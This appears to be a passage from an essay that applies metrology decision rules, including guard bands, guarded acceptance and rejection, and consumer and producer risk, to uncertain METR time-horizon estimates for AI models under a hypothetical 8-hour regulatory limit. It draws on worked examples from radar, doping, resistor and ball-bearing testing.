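Each AI has its own acceptance limit. The limit of 2 hours 20 minutes applies only to a test as imprecise as the December test of Opus 4.5. An AI that actually measured 2 hours 20 minutes would have had a more precise test, because the collection has more tasks near that length. On the same older tasks, METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 173 minutes, with an interval from 81 to 411 minutes. That gives u = 0.41 and an acceptance limit of 3 hours 30 minutes, so the model passes. Interpolating between this result and the one for Opus 4.5 suggests that the longest horizon that could pass on the older tasks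 was a little over 3 hours. The standard uncertainty of a horizon grows with the reading, and so does the guard band. In other kinds of measurement, OIML notes, the standard uncertainty often stays the same whatever the reading, as with a series of water samples tested by one procedure.

### Four verdicts instead of two

The version of the rule that the parties have chosen determines what happens to an item that doesn't pass. In the binary version that ILAC describes, everything above the acceptance limit fails. Under this version, Opus 4.5 would fail an 8-hour limit that it has a 79% probability of meeting.

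A binary guard band reduces wrong passes but increases wrong fails. Suppose every test had u = 0.62 and the rule were w = U. An AI with a true horizon of 12 hours would wrongly pass about 0.4% of the time, compared with 26% under simple acceptance. But an AI with a true horizon of 4 hours, half the limit, would wrongly fail 81% of the time.

ILAC's other version places a second guard band above the limit and has four outcomes. With w = U and u = 0.62 they are:

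| Measured horizon | Statement | Probability that the AI conforms |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 h 20 min | Pass | above 97.7% |
| 2 h 20 min to 8 h | Conditional pass | 50% to 97.7% |
| 8 h to 27 h 30 min | Conditional fail | 2.3% to 50% |
| Above 27 h 30 min | Fail | below 2.3% |

Opus 4.5 gets a conditional pass on both the December and January estimates. In ILAC's model wording, this means that the measured value was within tolerance but part of the uncertainty interval was outside it. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, would get a conditional fail, because its estimate is over the limit but part of the interval is under it. The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test therefore could not establish whether either model's horizon was within the limit.

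The four-way statement shows more of the uncertainty than a pass or fail does, but its middle categories are very broad. With the December uncertainty, an AI that measured 2 hours 25 minutes would have a 97% probability of conforming and one that measured 7 hours 55 minutes would have a 51% probability, yet both would receive the same conditional pass. A regulator given only the statement would lose most of what the test found, so it should also ask for the conformance probability.

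### What the laboratory must agree and report

ISO/IEC 17025 covers both the agreement made before a test and the report. In the clauses that ILAC reproduces, the laboratory must document the decision rule, taking into account the risks of false acceptance and false rejection and the statistical assumptions behind them. Its statement of conformity must identify the results it covers, the specification they meet or miss, and the decision rule applied, unless the specification already contains one. When uncertainty affects whether an item meets a limit, the laboratory must also report the uncertainty, either in the measurand's unit or relative to the measurand.

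A report of a horizon can meet these requirements fairly easily, because an uncertainty expressed as a factor is a relative uncertainty. A report on Opus 4.5 would give the 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes on the December 2025 tasks, with an expanded uncertainty, U, of a factor of 3.4 either way. It would also state the 8-hour limit, the guard band of U, the 2.5% maximum risk of a wrong pass, and the assumption of a bell curve on the log scale. The reported result would be "conditional pass".

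For horizons, the parties have to agree before the test on how to calculate u, as well as on the guard band. In a machine shop they usually know how the laboratory will calculate it. A lopsided bootstrap interval allows several defensible methods, which can lead to different verdicts near an acceptance limit. GPT-5's horizon is 3 hours 34 minutes, and the top of its interval is exactly 8 hours. With w = U, it passes if u comes from the whole interval. If u comes from the upper arm, the acceptance limit drops to about 3 hours 30 minutes and GPT-5 gets only a conditional pass.

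Corrections to the analysis can have the same effect. METR's correction of March 2026 could put Opus 4.5's time horizon as low as 4 hours 16 minutes. The acceptance limit at 5% risk, with the January uncertainty, is 4 hours 21 minutes. If the correction was that large and u stayed the same, a conditional pass would become a pass. An agreement should therefore fix the version of the analysis code and specify whether a later correction reopens a verdict.

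### The undecided zone

Readings that neither pass nor fail outright fall in an undecided zone around the limit. If the regulator accepts a 5% risk on each side, the zone for u = 0.62 runs from 2.9 hours (480/2.76 minutes) to 22 hours (480 × 2.76 minutes), so the top is 7.6 times the bottom. Using the upper arm for the guard band below the limit and the lower arm for the one above it shifts the zone down to between 2.4 and 18 hours, but the ratio is still 7.6.

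The best AIs' horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so this ratio can also be expressed as a length of time. A factor of 7.6 is 2.93 doublings. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days (interval 107 to 161). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a web page that tracks the series, gives 129 days (104 to 158) for METR's fit after the March correction. The table shows how long the leading AIs would take to cross the zone at different rates of growth. Its last column uses the January uncertainty for Opus 4.5, which gives a narrower zone of 4.3 to 14.7 hours.

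| Doubling time | Period it describes | Months to cross, u = 0.62 | Months to cross, u = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 2019 to 2025 | 18.9 | 11.4 |
| 131 days | Since 2023, January fit | 12.6 | 7.6 |
| 129 days | Since 2023, corrected fit | 12.4 | 7.5 |
| 89 days | Since 2024, January fit | 8.6 | 5.2 |

With the December uncertainty, the test could not give a clear verdict on any leading AI for about a year, the period when a regulator would most want one. Time horizons could also grow faster than in any row of the table. They rose from about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is one and a quarter doublings in two and a half months, although two such noisy estimates are weak evidence of a trend.

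Any errors in the doubling time or in u will also affect these durations, but the doubling time is the more robust of the two. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-ran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human completion times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the intervals around the horizons widened by 14%. If the December interval for Opus 4.5 also widened by 14%, the zone would span a factor of ten and take about 14 months to cross.

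The upper edge of the zone is less secure than the lower one because METR trusts its current tasks only up to 16 hours. A reading of 22 hours could not support an outright fail, so with the December uncertainty the test could give a trustworthy pass but not a trustworthy fail.

### Whether the guard band lowers the limit

A developer could object that a guard band changes the law. The limit permits horizons up to 8 hours, but an AI tested as imprecisely as Opus 4.5 would have to measure below 2 hours 54 minutes to pass, even at 5% risk. At the current doubling time, the leading AIs reach that figure about six months before they reach 8 hours. If release required a pass, the law would block AIs for those six months even though they complied with it. The developer would also be penalized for a shortage of long tasks that it did not cause.

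A metrologist would reply that the limit on the true horizon is still 8 hours, and that a better test would narrow the band without any change in the law. With a guard band of U, the AI with a true horizon of 4 hours has an 81% chance of not passing under the December uncertainty and a 55% chance under the January uncertainty. If U were a factor of 4/3, the precision that a shop scale's test would imply, the acceptance limit would be 6 hours and the chance of not passing would be about 0.2%.

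This reply is convincing for machined parts, because a shop that loses too much of its tolerance can buy a better gauge. It is less convincing for horizons. An AI developer can't buy a more precise version of METR's test, and if it wrote the extra tasks itself, it would know the test's content in advance. It could pay an independent body to write them, but the gain might not last. By doubling the number of long tasks between December and January, METR raised the acceptance limit for Opus 4.5 from 2 hours 20 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes. At 129 days per doubling, the leading AIs use up that gain in about three months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 capability update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

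The objection therefore correctly describes what would happen, at least while AIs improve faster than the tests. That doesn't make the guard band a mistake, since simple acceptance would let through far more AIs that exceed the limit. But because the guard band has this effect, whoever sets the limit should choose the guard band at the same time. If a legislature set the limit at 8 hours and left the guard band to a laboratory, the laboratory would be making a decision equivalent to six months of AI progress.

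### What a conditional result could do in law

Neither ISO/IEC 17025 nor ILAC's guidelines say what a regulator should do with a conditional result. A customer who buys a machined part can accept a conditional pass at a discount or ask the supplier to measure again, but a regulator deciding on a release has to say yes or no, at least for now.

The extra categories are pointless if a conditional pass always allows release or always blocks it. If it allows release, every AI that measures below 8 hours can be released, so the rule is simple acceptance without a ceiling on uncertainty. If it blocks release, the rule is binary guarded acceptance, which has a high rate of wrong fails.

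A regulator could instead order a retest, as in the pressure example from UKAS. This works when a better test is likely to settle the question. If Opus 4.5 measured 5 hours 20 minutes again, u would have to fall to 0.20 for it to pass with w = U. On the rough assumption that u is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, that would take about 770 tasks, more than three times as many as METR has. An AI that measured 7 hours would need about 7,000 tasks. Some AIs will always be too close to the limit for any practical test to settle the question, so the law needs a deadline and a default decision for when it expires.

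Retests also create a loophole if the developer can keep the best result. With w = U, an AI exactly at the limit has a 2.3% chance of passing any one test, but about an 11% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests. Pooling the results of every test into one estimate would close the loophole and reduce the uncertainty.

An evaluator could also leave the verdict to the regulator. UKAS points out that a laboratory need not state whether an item conforms unless the customer asks. It can report the value and its uncertainty and let the customer decide. METR already publishes its horizons with their uncertainty. The regulator would then have to publish its own rule before the test, for the same reason that a laboratory must agree on one beforehand.

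It could also use the conformance probability to attach different consequences to different degrees of doubt. An AI with a 95% probability of conforming might go on general release. One at 79%, like Opus 4.5, might go to a limited number of customers under monitoring while testers ran more tasks. One below 50% might have to wait. Refusing permission on those grounds would be easier to defend than imposing a fine, because a fine requires clear evidence that the AI exceeded the limit.

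## Speed radar and drug tests: failing only what measures beyond the limit by a margin

A regulator that fines a developer for exceeding the 8-hour limit needs good evidence that the AI's true horizon is over 8 hours. Guarded rejection provides this evidence by failing an item only if its measured value is beyond the tolerance limit by at least the width of a guard band. The acceptance limit is then outside the tolerance limit, which makes w negative. According to OIML, inspectors often use this rule when they want clear evidence of a breach before they act.

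Under this rule, a reading passes unless it exceeds the tolerance limit by more than the guard band. Claude Opus 4.5 has a measured time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, which is below the 8-hour limit, so it passes however wide the guard band is. For AIs with measured time horizons above 8 hours, the width of the guard band determines whether they pass.

### A radar threshold of 107 km/h

In OIML's first example, a police radar measures speeds between 50 and 150 km/h with a standard uncertainty of 2% of the reading. The speed limit is 100 km/h, and the police want to issue a ticket only if there is at least a 99.9% probability that the driver was over it. On a bell curve, this requires a reading 3.09 standard uncertainties above the limit. If v is the lowest such reading, then

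v − 100 = 3.09 × 0.02 × v

The unknown v is on both sides because the uncertainty grows with the reading. Solving for it gives

v = 100/(1 − 3.09 × 0.02) = 106.6, or about 107 km/h

A driver measured at 103 km/h gets no ticket, although the probability that they were speeding is 93%. A driver whose true speed is 107 km/h has an even chance of being measured below that and getting no ticket either. The police accept these misses to keep wrongful tickets very rare. At 95% certainty the threshold would be 103.4 km/h, only a few km/h lower, because the radar is so precise.

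### A steroid limit based on ten samples

The second example concerns nandrolone, an anabolic steroid that farmers are banned from using to make animals grow faster. Some animals produce it naturally, so the tolerance limit is 2.00 µg/L instead of zero. The laboratory wants to flag a sample only if there is at least a 95% probability that its true concentration exceeds the limit.

To find its measurement uncertainty, the laboratory adds a known amount of nandrolone, close to the limit, to each of ten blank samples and measures them. The results show no significant systematic error and have a standard deviation, s, of 0.20 µg/L.

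Ten samples determine a standard deviation only roughly, and the true one could be larger. The laboratory allows for this by replacing the bell curve with a t-distribution, which has a similar shape but thicker tails. Its thickness depends on the degrees of freedom, here nine, one fewer than the number of samples. For 95% certainty the multiplier rises from 1.645 to 1.83, and so

A = 2.00 + 1.83 × 0.20 = 2.37 µg/L

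A bell curve would have given 2.33. If the laboratory had obtained the same s from only three samples, the acceptance limit would have been 2.58.

A sample at or above 2.37 µg/L counts only as suspect, and the laboratory follows up with a confirmation test. That second test is a good reason to accept 95% certainty here when the radar example requires 99.9%. If the confirmation test used an equally strict limit and its errors were independent of the first test's, a sample exactly on the tolerance limit would exceed both acceptance limits only about one time in 400.

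Food and crop laboratories use the same logic. *Delta9-THC determination by the EU official method* proposes rejecting hemp only if its measured THC exceeds the legal limit by 1.65 standard uncertainties, or about 0.83U. The guard band in the 2017 edition of ISO 14253-1 has the same width but lies on the other side of the limit.

### Why the radar formula fails for horizons

A horizon's uncertainty also grows with the reading, so the radar formula looks like the natural one to use. With the December 2025 uncertainty for Opus 4.5, u = 0.62, and 95% certainty, it gives

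A = 8/(1 − 1.645 × 0.62) = 8/(−0.02)

This is about minus 400 hours. At 99.9% certainty the result is minus 8.7 hours. A time horizon can't be negative, so the formula gives no usable threshold at either level.

The formula assumes that the true value follows a bell curve in ordinary units, with a standard deviation equal to a fixed percentage of the reading. If that percentage is 62, no reading can give 95% certainty under the formula that the horizon exceeds 8 hours. That certainty requires a reading 1.645 standard deviations above the limit, but even zero is only 1.61 standard deviations (1/0.62) below the reading, and the 8-hour limit is closer. A higher reading doesn't help, because the curve widens in proportion. Even for a reading of 1,000 hours, the formula puts the probability of exceeding 8 hours at only 94.5%. Most of the remaining 5.5% falls on negative horizons, which are impossible.

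On a logarithmic scale the curve never reaches zero, and a threshold always exists:

A = T × e^(zu)

where z is 1.645 for 95% certainty and 3.09 for 99.9%. For u = 0.62 the thresholds are about 22 hours and 54 hours. The table compares the two formulas for an 8-hour limit.

| u | 95%, radar formula | 95%, log scale | 99.9%, radar formula | 99.9%, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (the radar) | 8.3 h | 8.3 h | 8.5 h | 8.5 h |
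| 0.10 | 9.6 h | 9.4 h | 11.6 h | 10.9 h |
| 0.25 | 13.6 h | 12.1 h | 35 h | 17.3 h |
| 0.37 (Opus 4.5, January 2026) | 20.4 h | 14.7 h | none | 25 h |
| 0.62 (Opus 4.5, December 2025) | none | 22 h | none | 54 h |

At the radar's precision, the choice of formula makes almost no difference, so the police can use the simpler one. The radar formula breaks down when u reaches 1/z, which is 0.61 at 95% certainty and 0.32 at 99.9%, and it starts to overstate the threshold well before that.

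The log-scale thresholds depend on which part of the interval is used to calculate u. A wrong fail happens when the true horizon is shorter than the estimate, so the relevant part is the one below the estimate. It gives a u of 0.50, which lowers the thresholds to about 18 and 37 hours.

They also treat u as exactly known, and the nandrolone example is a reason for caution about this. The December estimate depended on very few long tasks, so the width of its interval is uncertain. Nobody has worked out the right number of degrees of freedom for a horizon, but using the nandrolone laboratory's nine as an illustration raises the 95% threshold from 22 to 25 hours and the 99.9% threshold from 54 to more than 110 hours. A regulator could reasonably use the first threshold, but the second depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the tail.

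The test must also be able to confirm a reading at the threshold. The threshold stays within METR's reliable range of 16 hours only if u is at most 0.42 at 95% certainty or 0.22 at 99.9%. The January uncertainty for Opus 4.5 meets the first condition, but none of the January estimates considered earlier meets the second, not even o3's, which had the narrowest interval.

A wide guard band delays action against AIs that exceed the limit. If horizons double every 129 days, the leading AIs take about six months to go from 8 hours to 22, and about a year to go from 8 to 54. A regulator that required 99.9% certainty could not act against AIs with true horizons several times the limit.

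### One guard band for every laboratory

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) also uses guarded rejection, but its laboratories don't calculate their own guard bands. For certain drugs an athlete breaks the rules only above a threshold concentration, T. WADA sets a decision limit above it:

decision limit = T + 1.645 × uc_Max

where uc_Max is the largest standard uncertainty that WADA allows a laboratory to have at the threshold. ILAC quotes this formula from WADA's 2014 document as one way to avoid margins that differ between laboratories, since the guard band is the same whatever a laboratory's own uncertainty.

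The current document is TD2022DL, which German Sport University Cologne's *Decision limits for doping substances* lists with the date 1 January 2026. It replaced TD2021DL, according to LawInSport's *WADA releases four laboratory technical documents for 2022*. The figures below are from the Latvian translation of TD2021DL, WADA's *Izšķiršanas robežas apstiprinātā eksogēno sliekšņa vielu daudzuma noteikšanai ar analīzes metodēm* (2020). TD2021DL uses the same formula as the 2014 edition and rounds the result up to two significant figures.

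| Substance | Threshold | Maximum uncertainty | Threshold plus guard band | Decision limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salbutamol | 1.00 µg/mL | 10% | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Morphine | 1.00 µg/mL | 15% | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| Ephedrine | 10.0 µg/mL | 5% | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| Pseudoephedrine | 150 µg/mL | 5% | 162 | 170 |

The rounding gives athletes some extra protection. For pseudoephedrine, the decision limit exceeds the threshold by 2.7 times the maximum uncertainty instead of 1.645 times, which raises the certainty from 95% to 99.6%.

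In one of WADA's examples, a laboratory with an uncertainty of 3.6% measures ephedrine at 11.2 µg/mL and reports a violation because this exceeds the decision limit. If it had measured 10.8, the result would have been negative under WADA's rule, even though the probability that the athlete was over the threshold would have been about 98%. A guard band based on the laboratory's own uncertainty would have put the limit at 10.6. The laboratory would only advise the anti-doping authority to consider the 10.8 result when planning future tests.

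WADA also warns against counting the uncertainty twice. When a result is just above the decision limit, the laboratory's 95% interval can extend below that limit. This doesn't invalidate the finding, because the result should be compared with the threshold, and the guard band already covers the uncertainty in that comparison.

WADA's formula needs one change before a regulator could apply it to horizons. It calculates the uncertainty at the threshold and adds it to the threshold. This always gives an answer, but it treats the uncertainty in hours as constant. With u = 0.62, the limit would be 8 × (1 + 1.02), or about 16 hours. On the log scale, a reading of 16 hours gives only an 87% probability that the true horizon is over 8. A fixed guard band for horizons should therefore multiply the limit by a set factor instead of adding a set number of hours.

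### Two laboratories testing the same AI

Suppose the regulator caps expanded uncertainty at a factor of two, as discussed for simple acceptance, so that u is at most 0.35. The fixed threshold at 95% certainty would then be 8 × e^(1.645 × 0.35), or 14.2 hours. The next table compares this threshold with guard bands that each laboratory calculates from its own uncertainty. It also gives the chance that an AI with a true horizon of 16 hours, twice the limit, would fail.

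| Laboratory's u | Threshold, own guard band | Chance of failing the 16-hour AI | Threshold, fixed guard band | Chance of failing the 16-hour AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 11.1 h | 97% | 14.2 h | 72% |
| 0.35 | 14.2 h | 63% | 14.2 h | 63% |
| 0.62 | 22 h | 30% | may not issue verdicts | none |

If the laboratories calculate their own guard bands and all of them measure 13 hours, the most precise one fails the AI and the others pass it. Each verdict is defensible given what that laboratory knows. But a developer that can choose its tester would choose the least precise one, which has a 30% chance of failing a 16-hour AI, compared with 97% for the most precise. Guarded acceptance has the opposite effect, because a less precise test lowers the acceptance limit and makes passing harder. A regulator that uses guarded rejection therefore has more reason to control who does the testing.

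A fixed guard band removes this advantage and lets everyone know the threshold before the test, but it ignores some good evidence. If the laboratory with u = 0.20 measures 13 hours, there is a 99% probability that the AI exceeds the limit, yet the AI passes. The extra precision still has some value, mostly to the developer, because an AI with a true horizon of exactly 8 hours would wrongly fail 5% of the time at the laboratory with u = 0.35 but only 0.2% of the time at the one with u = 0.20.

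Without the ceiling, the laboratory with u = 0.62 could use the 14.2-hour threshold, and a reading at that threshold would carry an 18% risk of a wrong fail instead of 5%.

For AI time horizons, the fixed guard band is better when there are several testers, mainly because developers would otherwise gain from imprecise tests. If there is only one tester, disagreement between laboratories isn't a problem, and a guard band based on that tester's own uncertainty makes fuller use of each result.

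### What a fixed guard band needs

WADA can fix a maximum uncertainty because it knows how well its laboratories perform. It derives most of these maximums from interlaboratory comparisons, in which many laboratories measure the same samples. When WADA adds a substance before such data exist, an expert group has to approve the maximum, and WADA can revise it later.

Each year WADA sends laboratories three rounds of five samples that they know to be tests, and another five disguised as ordinary athletes' samples (Meija and Barroso, 2023, *WADA External Quality Assessment Scheme (EQAS) and its new statistical framework*). A laboratory must perform satisfactorily in these comparisons to gain and keep accreditation (Meija, Possolo and colleagues, 2024, *New statistical framework for interlaboratory evaluation of anti-doping testing results by WADA*).

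WADA's maximum uncertainties appear generous. In the first round of 2023, laboratories submitted 1,350 quantitative results, and none was three or more allowed standard deviations from the expected value. If the results had followed a bell curve with the allowed standard deviation, three or four would have been that far out. Meija and Barroso conclude that the existing evaluation is conservative.

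The new method combines a laboratory's results on several samples to separate the laboratory's constant bias from its random error. In an example with measurements of a steroid from 30 laboratories, it detects a significant bias at four. The older method had flagged only two of them.

Horizon testing has few comparisons of this kind, if any. The existing checks on METR's estimates changed the software platform or the analysis, but none used a second laboratory with its own tasks. Two laboratories that shared METR's tasks could agree closely and both be wrong.

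A proper comparison would have several organisations build task collections to the same specification and test the same AIs on them. The spread of their results on the log scale would show what maximum uncertainty the regulator could realistically set. Testing several AIs would matter as much as recruiting several organisations. If one organisation's tasks were unusually easy, its horizons would tend to be long for every AI, and the method that Meija and Barroso describe could detect that pattern.

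The first such figure would be rough. With five laboratories, the estimated standard deviation between them would have an uncertainty of about 35%, compared with about 13% for 30 laboratories. Drug testers also have reference samples, such as urine spiked to a known concentration, but nobody can build an AI with a known 8-hour horizon. So a horizon comparison could show whether laboratories agree with one another, but it couldn't reveal an error they all share.

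### Which mistake is worse

Using guarded acceptance implies that passing an AI over the limit is worse than failing one within it, while using guarded rejection implies the reverse. The certainty required to pass an AI under the first rule, or to fail one under the second, implies how much worse one error is than the other.

Suppose a wrong pass does c times as much harm as a wrong fail. If pc is the probability that the AI conforms, the expected harm of passing it is c(1 − pc), and the expected harm of failing it is pc. Passing does less harm when

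pc > c/(1 + c)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, c is 1 and the AI should pass whenever it probably conforms, which is simple acceptance. Guarded acceptance with a 5% risk makes sense if a wrong pass is 19 times as bad as a wrong fail (c = 19). Guarded rejection makes sense at 95% certainty if a wrong fail is 19 times as bad as a wrong pass, and at 99.9% certainty if it is 999 times as bad. Opus 4.5 has a conformance probability of 79% on the December estimate, so it should pass if a wrong pass is less than about four times as bad as a wrong fail. With u from the upper arm, that factor is three.

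This calculation treats all wrong passes as equally harmful, although the regulator would presumably worry more about an AI with a time horizon of 30 hours than one with a time horizon of 8 hours 5 minutes. Using it still requires the regulator to state a judgement that a phrase like "95% confidence" leaves implicit.

The case for guarded acceptance is strongest when a release is hard to undo. A developer can't recall an AI's weights after publishing them, but it can still release an AI that wrongly failed after a better test. In its list of rules, ILAC calls rejection only above T + U "uncritical", which is a poor description of a limit meant to prevent serious harm.

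Supporters of guarded rejection can reply that delay also harms the developer and people who would have used the AI. A horizon is only indirect evidence of danger, and an AI with a horizon slightly over 8 hours may be no more dangerous than one slightly under. Guarded rejection also gives the regulator a reason to pay for better tests, since it can't act without them.

A regulator could also use guarded acceptance for releases that can't be reversed and guarded rejection for fines. Claude Opus 4.6, with a measured horizon of about 12 hours, would then get neither permission nor a fine. With u = 0.62, the probability that its true horizon is over 8 hours is 74%, which is far too high for a guarded pass and too low for a guarded fail.

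## Resistors and ball bearings: the risk for one item and the risk across a population

After measuring an item, an inspector can work out the chance that passing it is a mistake. Metrologists call this the item's specific risk. For Claude Opus 4.5, it is 21% on the December 2025 estimate. A manufacturer that tests thousands of items also wants to know, before taking any readings, how many mistakes to expect from its decision rule overall. Metrologists call the average probability of a mistake across the population the global risk. A rule with a low global risk can still pass some items that have a nearly 50% chance of breaking the limit.

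Specific risk follows from the conformance probability, pc. UKAS gives the risk as 1 − pc for an item that passes and pc for an item that fails. Global risk also depends on how the true values are spread across the items the factory makes. If few items have true values near the limit, even a poor meter leads to few mistakes.

### Resistors: from a rule to its risks

In OIML's first factory example, a supplier makes resistors of 1,500 ohms (Ω), and a resistor conforms if its true resistance is within 0.2 Ω of that value. The supplier measures a sample with a very accurate meter and finds that the resistances follow a bell curve centred on 1,500 Ω, with a standard deviation of 0.12 Ω. About 10% of the resistors don't conform, which is too many to ship.

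A better machine would cost more than the supplier wants to pay, so it tests every resistor with a faster meter that has a standard uncertainty of 0.04 Ω. A resistor passes if it measures within 0.18 Ω of 1,500 Ω. The guard band at each end is 0.02 Ω, or 0.25U. Out of 100 resistors, the average result is:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conforms | 83 | 7 | 90 |
| Doesn't conform | 1 | 9 | 10 |
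| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The global consumer's risk is 1% and the global producer's risk is 7%, both as shares of all the resistors made. Inspection reduces the share of bad resistors among those shipped from 10% to about 1%. However, 7 of the 16 rejected resistors, or 44%, are good.

The calculation combines two probability curves. One, g(x), describes how common each true value x is in the factory's output. The other, h(m | x), describes how likely the meter is to read m when the true value is x. Their product is the probability density of that true value and that reading occurring together. The consumer's risk is the total of this product over every combination in which the true value breaks the limit and the reading passes. With one upper tolerance limit T and an acceptance limit A, this is

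RC = ∫[x from T to ∞] ∫[m from −∞ to A] g(x) h(m | x) dm dx

The producer's risk is the total over the combinations in which the true value respects the limit and the reading fails:

RP = ∫[x from −∞ to T] ∫[m from A to ∞] g(x) h(m | x) dm dx

The resistors have a limit at each end, so their integrals cover both sides.

A resistor that measures 1,500.18 Ω passes, but it is only half a standard uncertainty inside the limit, so on its reading alone there is a 31% chance that it doesn't conform. The global risk is still 1%, because most resistors measure well inside the limits.

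### Ball bearings: from a risk to a rule

OIML's second factory starts from the risk it will accept and works back to the acceptance limit. It makes ball bearings whose radial error motion, a small sideways wobble, must be less than 2 µm. In a large sample the wobble averages 1 µm with a standard deviation of 0.5 µm. A wobble can't be negative, so OIML replaces the bell curve with a gamma distribution, which starts at zero and has a long tail to the right:

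g(x) = (128/3) x³ e^(−4x)

Under this curve, 4.2% of the bearings exceed 2 µm. The test apparatus has a standard uncertainty of 0.25 µm, and the manufacturer wants a global consumer's risk of no more than 0.1%.

No formula gives the acceptance limit directly, so OIML calculates the risk for many guard bands w = rU and reads the answer off a graph. The consumer's risk falls to 0.1% at r = 0.65, which puts the acceptance limit at about 1.7 µm. The producer's risk is then about 7.5%.

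OIML explains this last figure by saying that about 75 "of every 1000 ball bearings that fail inspection" would conform. This must be wrong, because the integral for RP averages over all bearings made. The figure should be 75 of every 1,000 produced. Of those 1,000, about 42 exceed the limit, and inspection catches 41 of them. It also rejects 75 that conform, so nearly two-thirds of the 116 rejected bearings are good, not the 7.5% that OIML's sentence implies.

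### Shares of what?

The formal definitions of global risk have a similar problem. OIML defines the global consumer's risk as the probability that a non-conforming item will be accepted, which sounds like a share of the bad items. ILAC defines it as the average probability that an accepted item is non-conforming, which is a share of the accepted items. OIML's formula gives a share of all items. For the two factories, the possible readings give these results:

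| Question | Resistors | Ball bearings |
|---|---|---|
| What share of all items pass wrongly? (RC) | 1% | 0.1% |
| What share of passed items don't conform? | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| What share of non-conforming items pass? | 10% | 2.4% |
| What share of all items fail wrongly? (RP) | 7% | 7.5% |
| What share of failed items conform? | 44% | 64% |
| What share of conforming items fail? | 8% | 8% |

A customer who buys resistors cares about the second row, while someone worried about dangerous items being accepted would look at the third. A legal rule that allowed "a 2% risk of false acceptance" would need to specify which row the 2% applies to.

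The American calibration standard Z540.3 has this ambiguity. It caps the probability of incorrect acceptance at 2%, and its handbook gives six ways to comply. Deaver and Somppi, in *A Study of and Recommendations for Applying the False Acceptance Risk Specification*, explain that some methods average the risk over all items, one averages it over accepted items only, and others calculate it for the individual reading. They consider all six valid but think the cost of rejected units differs hugely between them.

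### What the inspector knew beforehand

The curve g(x) is a prior, which describes what the inspector believes about an item before measuring it. The prior can also change the specific risk after the item is measured. If both curves are bell-shaped, the best estimate of the true value is an average of the population mean and the reading, each weighted by one divided by the corresponding variance.

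The resistor population's standard deviation is three times the meter's, so the reading gets 90% of the weight in the best estimate. For the resistor that measured 1,500.18 Ω, the best estimate is 1,500.162 Ω. Its chance of not conforming falls from 31% to 16%, because values that far from the centre are uncommon, so the reading is more likely to be too high than too low.

If the population were much wider still, the reading would get almost all the weight and the inspector could ignore the prior. OIML calls the prior information in this case "meagre". Every conformance probability given so far comes from the formula Φ((T − y)/u), which assumes that the prior information is meagre.

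A laboratory that receives one unfamiliar instrument normally has little prior information about it, and ILAC notes that some people think the laboratory can then provide only specific risks. ILAC allows a rule based on global risk where the customer manages a known population of instruments. Such a customer keeps calibration records by model number and adjusts the time between calibrations so that a target share of instruments pass. Greenwood, Bosnjakovic and colleagues (2021), in *GUM-LPU uncertainty evaluation*, are more sceptical, because global risk concerns measurements that have not yet taken place and so arguably doesn't fit the definition of a calibration.

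### Why a 2% rule can pass an item at nearly 50%

ILAC gives a shortcut for keeping the global risk at or below 2%, taken from earlier work by Deaver and Somppi:

AL = √(TL² − U²)

TL is the permitted error on each side of zero. For a shop scale with a permitted error of 3 g and an expanded uncertainty (U) of 1 g, the acceptance limit is √(9 − 1), or 2.83 g. With a guard band equal to U, the limit would be 2 g.

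Judged on its reading alone, a scale that measures exactly 2.83 g has a 37% chance of breaking the limit. A better test raises this worst-case risk. If U were 0.3 g, the acceptance limit would be 2.985 g, and a scale at that limit would have a 46% chance. The shortcut's guard band shrinks faster than the uncertainty does, so the risk for a scale that just passes approaches 50%. The global risk stays low because fewer scales fall in the narrowing zone where the test can't tell good from bad.

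Delker (2021), in *Evaluation of Guardbanding Methods for Calibration and Product Acceptance*, calculated the effect of the shortcut when 5% of items are out of tolerance. About 0.6% of items wrongly pass if the permitted error is less than four times U. When the ratio of permitted error to U is 4, 2% of items wrongly fail, and when it is 1.5, 18% do. These results assume the errors and the products both follow unbiased bell curves.

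The shortcut looks convenient for horizons, since it needs only a limit and an uncertainty. But TL in the formula is a distance from zero error, the centre of the permitted range. On a log scale that distance depends on the unit of time, the same problem that the test uncertainty ratio has. With the December uncertainty for Opus 4.5 (U = 1.23 on the log scale), the same 8-hour limit gives:

| Unit | Logarithm of the limit | Acceptance limit from the shortcut |
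|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 10.27 | 7 h 26 min |
| Minutes | 6.17 | 7 h 4 min |
| Hours | 2.08 | 5 h 20 min |
| Days | −1.10 | none (negative square root) |

Opus 4.5 would pass in the first three rows, but an AI with a measured time horizon of 6 hours would pass with the horizon expressed in minutes and fail with it expressed in hours. No unit is more correct than another, so the formula has no meaning on this scale.

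The shortcut assumes that products cluster around the centre of the tolerance, so one could instead measure the distance to the limit from the middle of the population. If the typical AI had a horizon of 4 hours, that distance would be ln 2, or 0.69, which is smaller than U, so there would still be no acceptance limit. Delker concludes that a guard band of U is the only option for a one-sided limit when nothing can be assumed about the product distribution. For a test like the December one, that again gives an acceptance limit of 2 hours 20 minutes.

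### A hypothetical population of AIs

The full integral does work on a log scale if someone can describe the population. Suppose the AIs submitted for release have a median true horizon of 4 hours, and their horizons follow a bell curve on the natural-log scale with a standard deviation of 0.7, so about 95% of them are between 1 and 16 hours. Suppose also that every test has u = 0.62 and the rule is simple acceptance at 8 hours.

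The limit is ln(8/4) = 0.693 above the median on the log scale. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.7 puts it 0.990 standard deviations above the median. In a bell curve, 16.10% of the area lies beyond that point, so about 16% of the AIs exceed the limit.

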